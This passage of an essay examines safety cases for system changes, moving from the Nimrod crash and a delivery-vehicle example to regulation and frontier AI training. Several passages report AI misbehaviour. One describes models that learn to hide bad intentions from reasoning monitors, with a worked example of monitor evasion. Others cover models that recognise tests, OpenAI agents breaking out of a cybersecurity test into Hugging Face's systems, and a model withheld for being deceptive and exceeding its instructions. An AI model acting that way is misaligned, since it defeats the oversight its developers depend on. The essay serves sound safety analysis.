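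The delivery engineers could easily make this mistake. If their manager asks them to show that a one-second delay is acceptable, they will probably point out, correctly, that the streets are quiet, the vehicle is slow and most losses are short. An engineer asked to show that the delay was dangerous would have more reason to search the old recordings for people in the road.

Haddon-Cave quotes Tim Kelly, who developed the maintenance method with McDermid, on a similar problem. In an "apologetic safety case", developers who want to avoid an expensive redesign admit that something doesn't quite work as intended and then explain why it doesn't matter. Engineers making a late change to a finished product face the same pressure.

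In the 2014 mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that a regulator who reads a persuasive argument may adopt its writer's way of thinking. Ladkin asked why, if this bias is such a problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf don't suffer badly from it. The question is reasonable, but aviation's good record doesn't show that its approvers are free of bias. The 737 MAX crashes about five years later also make aviation a less reassuring example, because Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise an MCAS failure had survived certification.

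Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, considers it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept this as a credible criticism. They reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that companies only ever produce safety cases at the end of development. They also point out that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work or are worth the cost. Leveson's preferred methods need that evidence as much as safety cases do.

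Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, for example, uses it to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments instead of making the system safer. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases and called them invaluable when used properly. One bad safety case can't show whether safety cases work, because a team that already believed the aircraft was safe might have done any other analysis just as carelessly.

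### Defeaters and independent challenge

Engineers can counter the bias by writing doubts into the argument. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would invalidate a step in the safety case. It can concern a claim, its evidence or the reasoning between them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed eliminative argumentation, in which confidence in a claim grows as engineers rule out defeaters.

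| Target | Example for the delivery vehicle with the timer |
|---|---|
| A claim | It does not brake during a 0.8-second loss |
| The evidence | Testers unplugged the camera for good and never tried a brief loss |
| The reasoning | The picture could freeze, so the vehicle neither sees a person nor notices that it can't |

The frozen picture would endanger people with or without the timer. It contradicts the written assumption that the software always detects a loss, and an engineer could find it by asking how each assumption might be false. The brief loss is harder to find, because somebody has to think of a case that the tests left out.

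Defeaters also help after a change, because engineers can reopen old doubts. If the makers had written "a person may be in the road when the picture disappears" and answered it with "the vehicle brakes at once", it would have been clear that the timer invalidated that answer. This works only if somebody recorded the doubt. People writing a safety case may also choose doubts they already know how to answer, so it makes sense for somebody else to write at least some of them.

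There is little evidence about how well this works. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, reviews ways of calculating confidence in a safety argument and finds little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. This criticism applies to the calculations, not to recording doubts. But a count such as "nine of ten doubts answered" is a poor guide to safety if the unanswered doubt is about a possible fire.

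When the Nimrod safety case was signed off, 40 per cent of its hazards were still open, so it in effect contained a list of unanswered doubts that the people responsible disregarded. A rule that no change enters service with an open catastrophic hazard would have been stricter, but the team could have got round it by marking H73 "Tolerable", as it later did.

The Nimrod project also had an independent advisor, QinetiQ. The review found that QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. At the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave recommended giving the people who fly and maintain an aircraft a major role in writing its safety case, because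 they know how crews really use the aircraft.

An independent team had also warned the ministry in 1998 that fewer staff and growing demands were threatening the safety of the Nimrod fleet, according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review. In notes from a meeting that September, the warning was dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Over the following years, the ministry cut budgets further and did not monitor trends in fuel leaks or analyse past duct failures. When Haddon-Cave visited the Nimrods' base in 2008, two years after the crash, he heard many of the same concerns from staff.

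## What a safety case for a learned system must show after a change

Each change to the Nimrod added parts that an engineer could inspect. When a company retrains a learned system, there may be no separate part to inspect, but somebody still has to argue that the new version is safe enough. Training weakens three premises that arguments about conventional changes usually rely on: that the change affects only a known part of the system, that the tests cover the combinations of conditions that matter, and that the protective layers fail independently.

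A company may not know that its system has changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and may update without notice. Unlike an aircraft maker, the application's owner then can't freeze the configuration it assessed.

### Whether the change stays local

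When engineers change a written rule, such as the delivery timer, they can trace what depends on it. Retraining gives them no such rule to trace from, so they have to compare how the old and new versions behave.

Running both versions on the same inputs lets them reuse part of the old record. Whenever the new version fails, the old one either failed too or succeeded, and the second case is a negative flip. So:

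P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(negative flip)

Suppose the old version fails once in a million situations, and both versions process three million recorded situations with no negative flips. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the flip rate is one in a million, so the new version fails at most about twice in a million. Flips can occur only where the versions disagree, so the engineers need to know the right answer only for those recordings.

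Testing the new version on recorded drives works only if future situations resemble the recorded ones. It also gets harder once the old and new versions act differently. If the old vehicle stopped where the new one would have driven on, the recording can't show what the new one would have met ten metres later, so the engineers need a simulator from that point.

Developers can also keep a change local by retraining only one component and leaving hand-written limits in place around it. A speed limit enforced outside the model applies regardless of what the model has learned, but it protects people only from the dangers its designers anticipated.

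### Whether the tests cover the right combinations

Covering arrays need a list of conditions, but in a learned system the condition that matters may have no name, such as a certain kind of blur. Training can also make a condition matter that didn't before, as with the instructions that brought back bad behaviour in inoculated models. It can also move the limits that testers would otherwise check on either side of.

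If a language model can tell a test from real use, being tested is itself a condition that can affect its behaviour. Every test includes that condition, so running more tests won't reveal what the model does in service, where it is absent. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds for blocking models that do.

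The safety researcher Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, worries about problems too rare to show up in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations would probably not appear in 10,000 test conversations, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a service with ten million daily conversations.

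The best substitute for a complete list is probably a differential search, like the one that compared ACAS X with TCAS. It can vary pixels or wording that no tester would think to list. Developers can also record situations met in service that look unlike anything in their tests and add them to the next round. The safety case should state how large the search was and what it could vary.

### Whether the layers fail separately

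*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) recommends defence in depth, in which one layer of protection catches what another misses. It also warns that hazards are "neither isolated nor independent". A single round of training can weaken two layers together.

Many language models reason in writing before they act, so a monitoring program can read their reasoning. Developers might try to make such a model safer by penalising it for stating bad intentions there. The model could then learn to stop writing down those intentions but still act on them. OpenAI's guidelines therefore keep automated graders from seeing the reasoning during training.

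In a hypothetical example, a model attempts something forbidden in 1 task in 10,000, and the monitor misses 1 attempt in 100, so an attempt goes undetected in 1 task in a million. After retraining, the model makes half as many attempts but hides its reasons, and the monitor misses half of them. An attempt now goes undetected in 1 task in 40,000, which is 25 times as often as before, although a test of the model alone would show an improvement.

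Multiplying the old miss rate by the new attempt rate would hide any change in the miss rate caused by retraining. Developers need to know how likely the monitor is to miss an attempt by the *retrained* model, which they can estimate by provoking failures in that model and counting how many the monitor catches. They should repeat this measurement after each round of training. The failures must be realistic, because a monitor that catches crude staged attempts may still miss subtle ones.

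### A sample argument for the retrained delivery vehicle

Suppose the delivery company removes the timer and instead retrains the recognition software so that the vehicle stops less often. The original software treated dim and blurred pictures as lost, and the new version is trained to work with them. The braking software still brakes at once whenever the recognition software reports that it has no usable picture.

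The retrained software now determines when the vehicle counts as unable to see, which changes the meaning of the old claim that the vehicle always brakes when it cannot see. Engineers who traced only the wording of the safety case would miss this change because the wording is the same. A version check on the braking software would not reveal it either, since that software has not changed.

The company keeps the original picture check running. If that check classifies a picture as lost and the retrained software classifies it as usable, a written rule slows the vehicle to 2 metres per second.

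The company wants to claim that, on quiet streets at up to 5 metres per second, the retrained vehicle adds fewer than one pedestrian collision per 10 million hours. It offers four supporting claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Only the recognition software and the new speed rule differ from the original | Identical files for everything else | The other programs are the same |
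| The vehicle rarely drives on where the original's stop protected somebody | A replay of a million recorded hours, with no such case | Fewer than 3 added collisions per million hours |
| It copes with blur combined with other conditions | Simulated tests of every group of three settings among 20 conditions | No collision in the simulator that needs three or fewer of those settings |
| A misread picture leads to a slower impact | Track tests in which engineers force the software to report an empty street | The vehicle slows to 2 metres per second |

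One defeater for the second claim in service is that the blur that hides a person may also lead the software to report a clear, empty street. The company can answer this only in part. The original check still recognises the blur and slows the vehicle, and an impact at 2 metres per second has about a sixth of the energy of one at 5. But the vehicle would still hit a person very close ahead before it had finished slowing down.

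The other defeater is that the recordings may include too little driving in low sun. If the sun was low in only 1 per cent of the recorded hours, the replay includes just 10,000 such hours. Finding no harmful case in them supports an upper limit of 3 collisions per 10,000 low-sun hours, which could mean three a year for a fleet that drives a million hours a year. The company has no answer to this yet, so it leaves the defeater open and keeps the retrained vehicles off the street when the sun is low, while it collects more recordings with the original software.

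The safety case can claim only the limit established by the replay, 3 added collisions per million hours, which is 30 times higher than the limit the company wanted to claim. The simulated tests and the speed rule make a lower rate plausible, but neither provides a figure that would support the company's claim. Supporting it by replay alone would take 30 million recorded hours.

The company can support a smaller claim, that the vehicle is ready for a 10,000-hour trial that excludes low sun. If the rate of added collisions is at the upper limit set by the replay, the chance of one during that trial is about 3 per cent. That may still be too high for a change whose only benefit is fewer needless stops, and the safety case should name the person who accepted the risk.

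### What current rules require

Four sets of rules show how differently regulators and standards bodies treat a change to a learned system.

| Rule | Where it applies | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, third edition (2023) | Driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, voluntarily | An analysis of the change's impact and an updated safety case |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles, voluntarily | Renewed safety evidence for the changed AI, with monitoring in use |
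| US FDA change control plans (guidance of 2024, reissued in 2025) | AI-enabled medical devices whose makers choose to submit a plan | No new application if the change follows the authorised plan |
| EU AI Act (2024) | High-risk AI systems, by law | A new conformity assessment if the change is a "substantial modification" |

UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, ties measurements called safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case. For the delivery vehicle, one indicator could count how often a person appears in the road after the picture clears. A reading above the limit would show that a claim is false even if nobody has been hurt. Such indicators work well for latent interactions, provided somebody has chosen one that the interaction affects. ISO/PAS 8800 treats AI development for vehicles as a repeated cycle, in which problems found in use lead to new data, training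 and evidence.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks a manufacturer to describe its planned modifications, the method for making and checking each one, and their likely impact. The impact assessment compares the device with and without each modification, and covers how the modifications affect one another and their combined effect. Of the four, this comes closest to addressing interactions between changes.

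Testing each planned modification to a device alone and then all of them together would still miss some harmful combinations. With ten modifications, this plan requires testing 11 versions of the device. If two modifications are harmful together but a third hides the harm, all 11 versions could pass. Testing every pair would take another 45 versions. The plan also compares modifications with each other, so it covers a rare condition in the hospital only if the manufacturer thinks to test for it.

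Under the EU AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to latent interactions, because the provider has to know what the change does before it can tell whether a new assessment is necessary. A planned retraining with an unforeseen effect also falls outside the definition. However, the Act's risk management article requires providers to consider how measures for different requirements interact, and providers must monitor high-risk systems in use once those duties apply. Most road vehicles come under separate EU vehicle law.

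Developers of general-purpose models have their own obligations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models it has deployed externally and, for some risks, those it uses internally. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company will reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. Including integrations is sensible because many of the harness failures involved a single new tool, but the requirement again depends on someone noticing the increase in risk.

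### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began sketching such arguments for models more advanced than those available at the time. It considered capability tests sufficient to assess some severe risks from existing models, because those models lacked the abilities to cause the harm.

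A safety argument that relies on the model being unable to cause harm can fail all at once when an update makes the model more capable. Until then, developers have had little reason to test the monitors and barriers as thoroughly as they would if safety depended on them, so after the update people may be relying on protections with a short track record.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for keeping the safety argument current. The system uses performance indicators from UL 4600 and links claims to results that a computer can check. If a new result contradicts a claim, the system alerts the developers and shows which parts of the argument need review. The paper's worked example concerns a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

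This approach would greatly reduce the work of reviewing routine updates, and it uses results from service as well as changes in version number. But two indicators can each stay within their limits while the combination they describe becomes dangerous, for example when a model grows slightly more persistent and also gains a new tool. Someone would have to add an indicator for the pair. Cârlan and colleagues stress that the original argument must be correct.

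Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, defend safety cases in general but think AI safety cases have left out much of what made the method useful. Most of them concern the moment of deployment. They treat a model as safe because testers couldn't find a serious problem, whereas the case for an aircraft engine is based largely on decisions its engineers made and recorded during design. Feakins and colleagues also object to writing separate cases for different stages, such as the first stage of training, because the stages affect each other.

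If a developer filtered certain data out of training to keep a model from learning about weapons, and the safety case contains only the finished model's test scores, the team preparing the next version has no way to know that the filter was a protection. The team could remove it to improve the model's performance in chemistry, much as the delivery engineers removed a stop whose purpose nobody had recorded.

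Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. A good one does this, but that doesn't remove the confirmation bias that Haddon-Cave and Leveson described in older industries.

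*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that safety engineers commonly list the hazards first and then divide the argument among them. This approach can miss latent interactions, because a hazard that only two changes together can produce may not be on the list. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) raised a similar concern that AI companies' early safety policies neglected catastrophes that several models might cause together, or that might develop through a long chain of indirect causes.

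### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 29 September, OpenAI published "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page describes it as initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

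The blogger thezvi outlines the contents of such a safety case in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Before a training run, developers review the data and the results of earlier runs, and plan how to contain and monitor the model. They collect dissenting views through pre-mortems, in which people imagine that the project has failed and explain why. Senior staff must approve the run, and developers must be able to pause it or return to an earlier version.

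Of the items in the guidelines, pre-mortems and worst-case stress tests are the most likely to uncover a latent interaction. People who have to explain an imagined failure have a reason to combine circumstances that look harmless on a checklist. The guidelines also call for a complete account of the remaining risks, but thezvi worries about relying on enumeration. It would also help to list every change since the last run and say which ones the developers have tested together.

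The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company, so they don't apply to a harness change made after training. OpenAI has since filled part of that gap. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. At each stage, the company judges whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access. It is right to assess the protections together, since they may fail together, but the assessment depends on measuring them together.

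Outsiders will check some of these judgements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

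Apollo would learn most by examining these questions together, because training that rewarded subversion might also have taught a model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be left out of the published reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

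### Re-evaluate, stage, roll back or separate

Repeating every test after every change is the most obvious policy and usually the most expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the effects of OpenAI tightening its requirements after the Hugging Face attack. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and reported significant costs and delays to its research. In August, it said that many workloads would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems.

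Automation makes retesting cheaper. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI turned to automated evaluations that could keep pace with frequent updates. But rerunning old tests can't reveal a problem with a combination of conditions they never covered. If money is short, searching for differences between the old and new versions will probably find more latent interactions than rerunning every test.

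Even a thorough review misses some problems. Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with new safeguards and no internet access. Three weeks later, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

In a staged release, developers give a new version to a few users first and watch what happens. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

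The drawback is that people may get hurt before anyone learns of the problem. The delivery company can reduce that risk by watching for near misses instead of waiting for a collision. If collisions happen once in 10 million hours and near misses are 100 times as common, the company has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one near miss in 300,000 hours, with only 0.03 collisions expected in that time.

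OpenAI's expanded monitoring system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That is fast enough for a long training run but too slow for a vehicle 3.5 metres from a pedestrian.

David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches before resigning, objects to releasing systems and learning from the results. In a letter described in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he argues that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". He wants layered protections like those of a nuclear plant. His objection is decisive where a single failure would be catastrophic, because starting with a small number of users does not necessarily limit the damage. It has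 less force for a chatbot that sometimes picks the wrong word, because the company can correct the mistake before it does much harm.

Rollback limits how long a failure lasts, if someone notices it. It also brings back the problem that the fix had solved, as it did for A320 pilots who lost their pitch limit. Rollback is itself a change, and a company should test it before needing it, because an agent may have saved memories or acquired tools since the update that its old version never encountered.

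A change is easiest to reverse before release. In September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after finding it more deceptive about what it had done, and more inclined to exceed its instructions, than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Users kept the older model, and OpenAI hopes to train future versions from the same base. Ordinary internal tests could catch these regressions, but a failure that required a rare combination of conditions would more likely have appeared after customers had begun to depend on the new version.

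Limiting simultaneous changes makes failures easier to explain. If a company releases ten changes a month apart, it has a good idea which one to suspect when something fails, but the last arrives nine months later than it would have in a single release. Developers of learned systems also often combine changes in one training run, and separating them means paying for more runs. A new change can still interact with an old one under a one-at-a-time rule, as the harness experiments showed, so the company still has to test new and old changes together.

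All of these policies can delay a fix that people need. Suppose new braking software for the delivery fleet would prevent one injury every 100,000 hours but has a latent interaction that injures someone once every 10 million hours. If the company waits three months to investigate, the fleet drives 250,000 hours without the fix, which leads to an expected 2.5 injuries that the fix would have prevented. Releasing it at once would cause an expected 0.025 injuries over the same period. Waiting would be better only if the hidden danger were more than 100 times greater and the investigation found it.

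For the timer, by contrast, waiting is the better choice, because a three-month delay would only cause more needless stops. A company therefore needs to say what harm will continue while it waits, as well as what harm the change might do. It can often reduce the continuing harm in the meantime by restricting use, as operators of the RBMK plants did before engineers replaced the control rods.
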